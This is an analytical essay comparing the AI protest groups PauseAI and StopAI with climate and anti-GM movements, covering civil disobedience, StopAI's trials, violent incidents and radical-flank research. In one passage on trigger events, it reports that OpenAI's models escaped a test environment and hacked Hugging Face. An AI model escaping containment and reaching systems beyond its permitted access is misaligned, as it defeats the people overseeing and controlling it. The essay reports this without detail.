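# Climate and environmental activism as template and warning for PauseAI and StopAI

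## The AI protest groups and their split over breaking the law

PauseAI and StopAI are protest groups that oppose the race to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Members of both fear that a system smarter than people could lead to human extinction, and they protest at the companies closest to building one: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the training of the most powerful systems and stays within the law. StopAI, which began in San Francisco in 2024, wants a permanent ban and blocks office doors to press for it. Supporters and opponents often tell the two groups to learn from the environmental movement, either by copying it or by avoiding its mistakes.

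Street protest came late to this field. Most people who worried about advanced AI sought change through expert advice, lobbying and jobs in companies or government, without public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the gains they could point to: an executive order from the Biden administration in October 2023, a British institute that hires staff from leading laboratories to evaluate AI models, and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU has since postponed part of its act. Meanwhile, investors and technology executives backed a network of campaign funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour AI. Advocates of protest think only large numbers of people can offset money on that scale.

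### PauseAI and its rule against lawbreaking

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The forum post *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action* quotes the letter, which also called for outsiders to be able to verify the pause and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

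Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the group took its name from the letter and that the institute is now its largest single funder. Its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its demand has stayed close to the letter's. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". Supporters dislike the label "anti-AI", and some wrote to Transformer that many members work in AI development and were excited about the technology before they came to fear where it was heading.

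PauseAI says it grew from one country into a network of national organisations. It reports coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024 and its largest demonstration up to then outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. PauseAI US is a separate organisation founded and run by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. Attendance was often low in the early years, and Elmore once said on a podcast that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

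PauseAI forbids civil disobedience, which means openly and nonviolently breaking a law for a political end, such as by blocking a door and accepting arrest. Elmore's remarks to Goldman suggest two reasons. She wants "democratic change through democratic means", and she says the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views. The rule also suits the group's political plan. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already popular with the American public and that the group must at all costs keep the issue from dividing the parties. A photograph of an arrest could also hurt campaigners who spend their weeks meeting members of Congress.

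### StopAI's blockades and court cases

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI before they founded StopAI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that the two wanted to break the law. PauseAI likewise told Transformer that its leaders would not let them carry out illegal actions. Both accounts come from the side that expelled them. PauseAI US also says that it has not worked with StopAI since StopAI was founded. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, which is consistent with that claim only if the protest took place before StopAI was founded.

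StopAI (often written "Stop AI") also makes a stronger demand than PauseAI. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. This makes StopAI the radical flank of the protest movement, meaning the part whose tactics or demands go further than those of the moderate groups. The term is relative, since PauseAI's pickets may already look bold to ControlAI, a campaign group that organises no demonstrations and instead persuaded British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk.

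StopAI announced its first sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024. In the press release, it claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of offices and data centres. One of its organisers, commenting in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, was more modest, writing that a few people could be a thorn in OpenAI's side and draw public attention, but that stopping AI development would then take many communities acting together. The organiser also said that StopAI would refuse to work with anyone whose plans were not peaceful.

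Blockades continued until February 2025. On 22 February, members chained and locked OpenAI's doors and refused to leave. Police detained several people, including Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley. Prosecutors charged those two and Kirchner with misdemeanours. The protesters saw a trial as an opportunity. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that one of them claimed a "right of necessity". A necessity defence holds that a person may break a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm, so it depends heavily on whether the harm is imminent. Kaufmyn told reporters that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. In November 2025 a member of the defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify.

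Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) reports that a jury convicted her in June 2026 of those two offenses, unlawful assembly and refusal to disperse. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the notion "that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gives the sentence as 14 days less time served, or about a week in jail. She reported to jail on 14 August, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. That is true only of jail sentences, because police had booked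 Reichstadter into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

The blockades probably achieved little. They did not visibly slow any company, and Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes a loosely organised group with scattered press coverage that struggled to build support in San Francisco, even as public anger over data centres grew. StopAI also made enemies among people who share its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety, and called the chair of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic a murderer.

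### The lockdown of November 2025 and the attack of April 2026

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". In a statement that day, StopAI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stood in the way of his buying weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI US restated its commitment to nonviolence and to the law. The reports describe a threat, and an alleged assault inside StopAI, but no attack on OpenAI's staff. Kirchner disappeared, and in mid-April 2026 Goldman wrote that he was still missing.

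In the second episode, on 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Both protest groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

He had, however, visited both groups' online spaces. PauseAI said that he joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. One, from 3 December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore pointed out that the server is global and open to anyone, that PauseAI US organises through other channels, and that he never held a role. StopAI said that he introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get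 me banned?" The answer was a firm yes, and he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. Most of these details come from the groups, which had strong reasons to distance themselves from him. Still, nothing in Goldman's account shows that either group recruited, directed or encouraged him.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and long-standing critic of both groups, thinks this misses the point. She grants that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, some young and anxious followers in search of a purpose will believe them and act, whether or not anyone tells them to. As evidence she cites a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time is left. The film's interviewer, the podcast host John Sherman, is arguably a better example for her case than Elmore. The Center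 for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired him in 2025 and soon parted with him after it came out that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks.

Mauro Lubrano, who teaches at the University of Bath and wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warns against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He cites the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, he says, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines that were upending their lives. He therefore advises engaging with the AI groups. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five leaders, similarly argues that nonviolent organising gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

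Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt disagree less than it seems. A group can be peaceful, as Lubrano says, and its message can still drive an unstable listener to violence, as Weiss-Blatt says. They do disagree about whether voicing such fears in public leads to more violence or less. One suspect's behavior is too little evidence to settle that question for thousands of followers, and Moreno-Gama's fits either view. He sought out both groups, but he fell silent at StopAI as soon as he learned that it would not tolerate talk of violence.

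### San Francisco, July to December 2026

The protests continued after the violence. On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind banners reading "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI" (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Lawbreaking also spread to other cities. In August, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

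More than 100 people gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day of the company's stock-market debut. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Around noon dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway, and at about half past two police arrested four of them. Police also arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq building in New York that day, but according to Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, the main complaint there was that ordinary people's pension funds would bear the losses if AI shares collapsed.

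Reichstadter was one of the four in San Francisco, but his current relationship to StopAI is unclear. StopAI said in April that it had removed both founders in 2025. Yet KQED called him a StopAI member when police arrested him that December, and Gazetteer SF captioned him as a StopAI activist beside Kaufmyn in mid-2026. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) calls him a co-founder and reports StopAI demonstrators with signs outside the same building. He is a co-founder whatever his present role, and captions are weak evidence of membership. He is best described as a founder whom StopAI says it removed and who still protests beside its members.

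Some participants found the November rally too gentle. In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) praised the turnout for an event planned only a couple of days ahead, but objected to signs full of inside jokes and appeals to Anthropic's conscience. He argued that such signs treat the company as an ally to be scolded, and that a reporter would take the protest for a dispute between allies.

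Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same offices. He listed eight conditions and promised to stop if anyone met one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that his demands included an end to work on recursive self-improvement and the use of at least 80% of Anthropic's cash and revenue to lobby for a treaty. On 2 December he was in his tenth day. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the urgency of the movement's warnings and its willingness to take drastic measures.

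### Why the comparison is with environmentalism

People who argue about that gap usually cite environmental examples. Climate change, like the danger these groups fear from AI, is a global harm that lies partly in the future, and rich companies profit from the activity that causes it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that both causes deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". Some people have also worked on both causes. De Simone began his career in environmental policy, which left him distrustful of industry, and he cites Exxon's false statements about fossil fuels. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist until he moved to AI safety in 2021, doubts that an alliance with the wider opposition to AI would do any good. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) reports that the groups Climate Defenders and Planet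 Over Profit helped occupy the lobby of Anthropic's New York office in November 2026. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens StopAI's methods to those of two British climate groups, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Waging Nonviolence (2025) argues more hopefully that if one teenager with a placard could set off a worldwide movement of school students, a movement for AI safety could grow just as suddenly.

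## Mass protest: Fridays for Future, Extinction Rebellion and the campaign against GM crops

In August 2018, Greta Thunberg, aged 15, skipped school to sit with a placard outside the Swedish parliament and demand faster cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. She was alone on the first day, but other pupils soon joined her and began striking on Fridays under the name Fridays for Future. In September 2019, organisers counted several million people worldwide in a single week of strikes.

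Extinction Rebellion grew by breaking the law, almost as fast as Fridays for Future. It began its public campaign in autumn 2018, and in April 2019 its members occupied bridges and road junctions in central London for eleven days. Police made more than 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. In June Parliament wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law, meaning Britain would by then emit no more greenhouse gas than it removed from the air.

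It is hard to say how much of this the protesters caused. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits Extinction Rebellion's summer uprising of 2019 with bringing the words "climate emergency" into Parliament, but that uprising took place in July, two months after the vote. The April occupation fits the dates better. As for the net-zero law, ministers had asked their official climate advisers about a target date in October 2018, before the group's first large action, and the group wanted 2025, not 2050. The protests probably sped up a decision that was already coming.

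### The 3.5% rule

Extinction Rebellion's founders took their strategy partly from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had compiled a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth then noticed that every campaign with the active participation of at least 3.5% of the population at its peak had succeeded. For Britain that would mean about 2.3 million people.

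The rule is hard to apply to climate protest because those campaigns set out to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or secede. A regime falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying it, and a huge crowd makes that more likely because it includes their friends and relatives. An elected government weighing a carbon target does not face that threat and can often wait for the crowd to go home. The rule is also only a correlation. A movement that can bring out one person in thirty has probably already won over much of the country, and that support may explain its success. Chenoweth has since found two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, and has warned organisers against treating the figure as a law.

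Extinction Rebellion never came near the threshold of two million people in Britain, but British policy still changed, so the threshold is a poor guide to either success or failure. It is unclear whether any AI group has adopted it as a target. In the United States it would mean about 12 million people. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* puts the number who had pledged to join a march on Washington against superintelligent AI at little over 1,000.

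### Activism first, plans later

In February 2023, after Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that berated its users, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel made an early call to copy climate protest. In his essay *I am Bing, and I am evil*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he asked readers to imagine somebody in 1970 who was fully convinced of the dangers of climate change. That person would have had no foolproof plan and could have found excellent reasons to think global coordination impossible, but Hoel thinks activism was still the right move. He summarizes what works for climate activists as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He was hopeful about AI because only a handful of companies could afford to build the most powerful systems. He suggested throwing soup on OpenAI's doors, but added that violence always backfires.

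The comparison with 1970 is weaker than it sounds, because a campaigner who started then had half a century to work, and global emissions rose for most of it. Hoel allows that humanity may deserve a D for its handling of climate change and nuclear weapons, and counts that as a pass. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years need humanity to handle it better than that.

A writer from the climate movement took the argument further that spring on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The writer argued that petitions and open letters tend to stall once they threaten a profitable industry, so people worried about AI should prepare for civil disobedience. In one example from the technology industry, employees of Amazon, Google and other companies planned a climate walkout in 2019, and Amazon promised to reach zero carbon by 2040 the day before it took place. The writer also warned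 that tactics rarely work when copied directly from one movement to another.

Two objections challenge the core of Hoel's advice. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, grants that climate activists won a lot of money for renewable energy. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is harder to speed up with money because progress is difficult to measure and the goal keeps changing. This matters less to PauseAI, which wants a halt more than research funding. But wind and solar power also gave governments something to support, and nobody has an equivalent for frontier AI.

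The other objection is to the idea that plans can wait. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that popular movements cannot change their demands as fast as AI changes. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. PauseAI partly avoids this problem by asking for a pause on "the most powerful" systems, whatever those are at the time, and by November 2026 some protesters had switched to demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. But they were a few hundred well-informed people, and Leicht is writing about movements of millions.

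### Five ingredients, eighteen months on

In June 2025, Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that five factors decide whether a movement grows rapidly: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. AI activism had little of any of these at the time. It had more by late 2026, though the gains were uneven.

Grievances have grown the most. In 2025 Social Change Lab thought people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a spring 2026 NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a mid-2026 post by a technology founder, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states that oppose data centres, and says they blocked or delayed $130 billion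 of construction in the first three months of the year. The people in these groups are angry about water, electricity bills and noise, and very few of them are protesting against superintelligence.

A trigger event has arguably happened, with little effect. The organiser Bill Moyer used the term for a shocking and highly publicised incident that vividly shows the public a serious problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was certainly shocking. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups' reactions. In the first round, in late July, the moderators cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and conservatives were unmoved. In the second, in August, they instead described the Hugging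 Face incident, which most participants had never heard of, and catastrophic risk suddenly seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

That is encouraging for campaigners, but the groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the story may not explain the whole effect. An event that horrifies people once a moderator explains it could still help build a movement, but it becomes a trigger event only if somebody makes it widely known.

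The movement against AI has no figure like Greta Thunberg either. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the technology, warned of human extinction, but news coverage moved on to other subjects. The movement's nearest equivalent to a popular champion is Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Sanders brings a large following, but he was famous for opposing billionaires long before he took up AI.

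The protesters have far less money than their opponents. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign network, says it has raised $140 million. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab was asking donors for $52,750 to test which messages move people. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that opposes the network, which puts activists who protest outside Anthropic in an awkward position.

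Activists now have slightly more political opportunity. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In June 2026, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies. This shows how unsettled the politics are, but people who owned shares in OpenAI would have another reason not to want a pause.

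### Pull the Plug and the demand for citizens' assemblies

The most direct link between the two movements is Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. In late 2025 she and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set up a British group called Pull the Plug. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of residents hears evidence, debates it and makes recommendations. Extinction Rebellion had demanded one on climate, and committees of Parliament convened one with 108 members in 2020, but its recommendations were not binding.

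In February 2026, Pull the Plug and PauseAI marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. The marchers included illustrators who said AI companies had taken their work, people worried about data centres, and a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple and barely mentioned AI. The day ended with a kind of assembly, where small groups discussed their fears.

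The demand suits a crowd like that, because people who disagree about what to do can still agree on who should decide. It also carries a risk for PauseAI, since an assembly with real power might hear the evidence and vote to continue building AI.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

Charlie Harrison tried to measure the effect of protests in two studies he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. He took the probability of an outcome with the protests and subtracted its probability without them. If a law had a 30% chance of passing without protests and an 80% chance with them, he credited the protests with 50 percentage points. Harrison had originally subtracted the probability without protests from 100%, but he changed this after a reader pointed out that it inflated every figure, because an outcome that happened was not necessarily certain to happen.

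Harrison credits protest with 40 to 70 points for Britain's 2019 climate policy, the highest range on his list, and 30 to 50 points for Europe's moratorium on genetically modified (GM) crops. He thinks Extinction Rebellion brought the net-zero pledge forward by one to three years. The top of the climate range looks too high, because ministers were already asking about net zero in 2018. Harrison spent only two to four hours on most cases and had joined AI protests himself. He also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so his list cannot show how often protest works. The GM study is more solid, because he spent 70 to 80 hours on it and surveyed six historians.

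The GM case is also the better match for AI. Powerful companies were selling a new and very profitable technology, and no disaster had shown it to be dangerous. Activists had questioned it since the 1980s, but the public had taken little notice. A series of trigger events followed. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and the first GM crops reached Europe the same year. In February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly had nothing to do with GM food, but press coverage grew and turned hostile, and campaigners were ready to use it.

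Opinion shifted fast. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose in nearly every EU country:

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Britain | 33% | 51% |

Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. The other big chains followed within about a year. Some activists tore up test fields, often in secret, which made trials expensive to guard. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison found no demonstrations in the tens of thousands, so a campaign does not necessarily need large crowds to succeed.

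The campaigners also had allies in the French and German governments, which included Green parties, and EU rules gave individual countries a great deal of power. From 1997 several governments banned crops that the EU had approved. In June 1999 five of them refused to approve any new ones, which was enough to stop approvals across the EU. Companies facing differing national bans then began to support stricter common rules. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

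AI protesters have a worried public and perhaps the beginnings of a trigger event. They have sympathetic politicians, but no party in government wants a pause, which Harrison in 2023 considered their biggest handicap. They also lack the vetoes. Harrison reads the EU's AI Act as stopping member states from setting stricter rules for the most powerful models, and he expected companies to leave any American state that restricted training.

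For AI, the nearest equivalent to a ban on GM crops is a local planning decision. In Pennsylvania, a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to stop a proposed data centre, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A French ban on GM maize kept the crop out of French fields, but a data centre that moves from Pennsylvania to Texas trains the same model, and if the danger is human extinction, people in Pennsylvania are no safer.

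Harrison's optimism about the AI industry's weakness is out of date, because AI protesters now face a far richer industry than the one European campaigners against GM crops beat. In 2023 he valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, and he judged that biotechnology companies, which spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, had been the stronger lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic are now worth vastly more, and Leading the Future alone claims to have raised more than $140 million.

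### Protest without a scientific consensus

Most plant scientists consider GM crops safe, and Harrison agrees that Europe over-regulated them. PauseAI is often accused of lacking scientific support too. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that it copies the form of climate protest without the scientific consensus behind it, and compared blockading an AI company over extinction to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the middle of the 19th century. Defenders of PauseAI say 1988 is a closer comparison, when the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. They add that no other industry would be allowed to impose even a 1% chance of killing everyone. The critic replied that a movement that predicts doom within a few years will lose its credibility if the doom doesn't arrive, and could then do nothing about a later danger.

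The GM campaign shows that protesters can win without the support of scientists. This is worrying, because it means a movement can also win when it is wrong. Tactics that worked for a ban in Europe may not work for a treaty between rival countries. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals followed the discovery of the ozone hole, and scientists inside the American government pushed for it. DuPont, a major producer, stood to profit from substitutes, which also helped. PauseAI has an advantage that climate protesters lacked, because some of the companies it opposes publicly share its fear. Anthropic, for example, has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

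### Extinction as a recruiting message

Even people who accept the danger may not turn out to protest against it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so they could not rate everything highly. Jobs came first, with children close behind, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper suggests that people push away reminders of death and struggle to picture a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

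The method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show how many people any of them would bring onto the street. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who feared for their jobs rarely saw job loss as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a March 2026 Social Change Lab trial with 3,467 British adults, which measured willingness to act on a scale where the best theme, environmental harm, scored 100. Jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. The two studies' results differ on jobs, but extinction was a poor recruiting message in both, and the small crowds at AI protests fit that result. Both studies predate the Hugging Face break-in, which might have improved extinction's score.

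The obvious remedy is to march about jobs and data centres first and bring up extinction later. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that these complaints all stem from a few unaccountable billionaires having too much power. Leicht expects such a coalition to drop extinction once the bargaining starts, because it is the issue most members care about least. GM campaigners never faced this problem because the same ban satisfied farmers, shoppers and environmentalists, even though they opposed GM crops for different reasons. By contrast, a law that protects illustrators' copyright or a town's water supply can pass without slowing the training of frontier models.

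## Just Stop Oil and the radical flank effect

Just Stop Oil got press coverage with very few people. The British group appeared in 2022 with one main demand, that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members blocked roads, interrupted sports matches and threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion brought at least a hundred times as many people to a march in London as Just Stop Oil ever gathered, yet Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that most British press coverage of the group was hostile.

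The publicity did little to spread the group's message. In July 2023, 83% of the 250 people in a small survey had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 of them could say roughly what it wanted. In another survey, 16% of the public viewed it favourably. Supporters of disruptive protest reply that an unpopular group can still be useful if it wins support for more moderate groups with similar aims. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. If the moderates lose support instead, the effect is negative.

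### Contrast and contamination

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of donations to American civil rights organisations. He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups, such as the NAACP, as more radical Black organisations became prominent, and he saw no sign of a white backlash in the groups' finances. But donations are not the same as public opinion, and cause and effect are hard to separate in a historical record, because radicals sometimes turn to harsher tactics when moderates are already making progress.

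Haines's result fits what psychologists call contrast. Someone who has just heard about activists throwing stones may find a group that organises petitions more reasonable than before. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, described it to Grist, an environmental news site, as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach". The opposing effect is contamination, or guilt by association, in which people who dislike the stone-throwers extend their dislike to everyone with a similar cause. Both can happen in the same person, and the net effect depends on which is stronger.

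*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Each participant read about an invented group, whose tactics and demands the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year.

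Radical tactics increased support for moderate groups, but radical demands did not. Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics, compared with 69.3 among the rest. In the animal rights experiment, the averages were 5.25 and 5.01 out of 7. Both differences were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The effect did not depend on party affiliation among Republicans and Democrats, and support for climate policy did not fall.

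As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, the design encouraged participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about the moderates straight after the radicals. With a longer gap, they might have remembered only that activists of this kind throw stones. The experiment also didn't include newspapers or politicians trying to convince participants that the two groups were the same.

### The M25 survey

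A Just Stop Oil protest let researchers look for the radical flank effect outside the laboratory. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the group's members climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, stopping traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterwards. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, 2024) reports that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group. On the survey's scales, each one-point increase in awareness was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support.

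The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7% over the fortnight. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) attributes that whole rise to the flank effect and converts it into 2.02 million new supporters. The fund pays for disruptive protest, and its reading overstates the effect. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each point was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth, so greater awareness explains about 0.02 points of support. Average support rose by 0.06 points. Even if the link is causal, it accounts for about a third of that increase.

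COP27, the United Nations climate summit, may explain much of the rest. It ran from 6 to 18 November, and the survey had no control group of people who heard about the summit but not the blockade. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who hears about a protest. The survey could also detect little new awareness, since 87% of respondents said they already knew of Just Stop Oil. They reported their own awareness, and the first round of questions may have made them notice the group in the news. Asking about a radical and a moderate group together also encourages respondents to make the comparison that the researchers wanted to detect.

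Social Change Lab argues that if the summit had produced the link, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policy, and they did not. This answer is only partial, because some people may have paid more attention to environmental groups that fortnight and warmed to the one they already liked. The survey also found no link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Among people who felt little connection with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies slightly less.

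### Why other studies disagree

The largest experiment suggests the opposite. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a 2025 preprint by Fuller and colleagues, reports results from a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were assigned to a control group. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate group.

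Those losses match the results of *The activist's dilemma* (2020), in which Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six and for its cause in five. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments that found a benefit for moderates, so the conflicting results do not come from two groups of researchers with opposite sympathies.

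Other experiments found that disruptive protest reduced support only for the activists involved. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 people in Germany a news story about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. When the protesters blocked the street instead of standing in the park next to it, average support for their action fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale. Support for their demands and feelings about Fridays for Future did not change. The participants were volunteers who leaned further left than the country as a whole, although the results looked similar among centre-right voters.

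Nylund and colleagues likewise found that only the activists' image suffered. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes their two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building seemed less moral to participants, and received less support from them, than activists who held placards. In the British experiment, support for the wider climate movement did not fall, and concern about climate change and intentions to act both rose.

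The British and French results disagree partly because the teams measured different things. A person can become more worried about the climate and still refuse to back a carbon tax, so the results may both be right. The baselines also differed, since Nylund and colleagues compared extreme protest with peaceful protest, while the French researchers compared extreme protest with a control condition.

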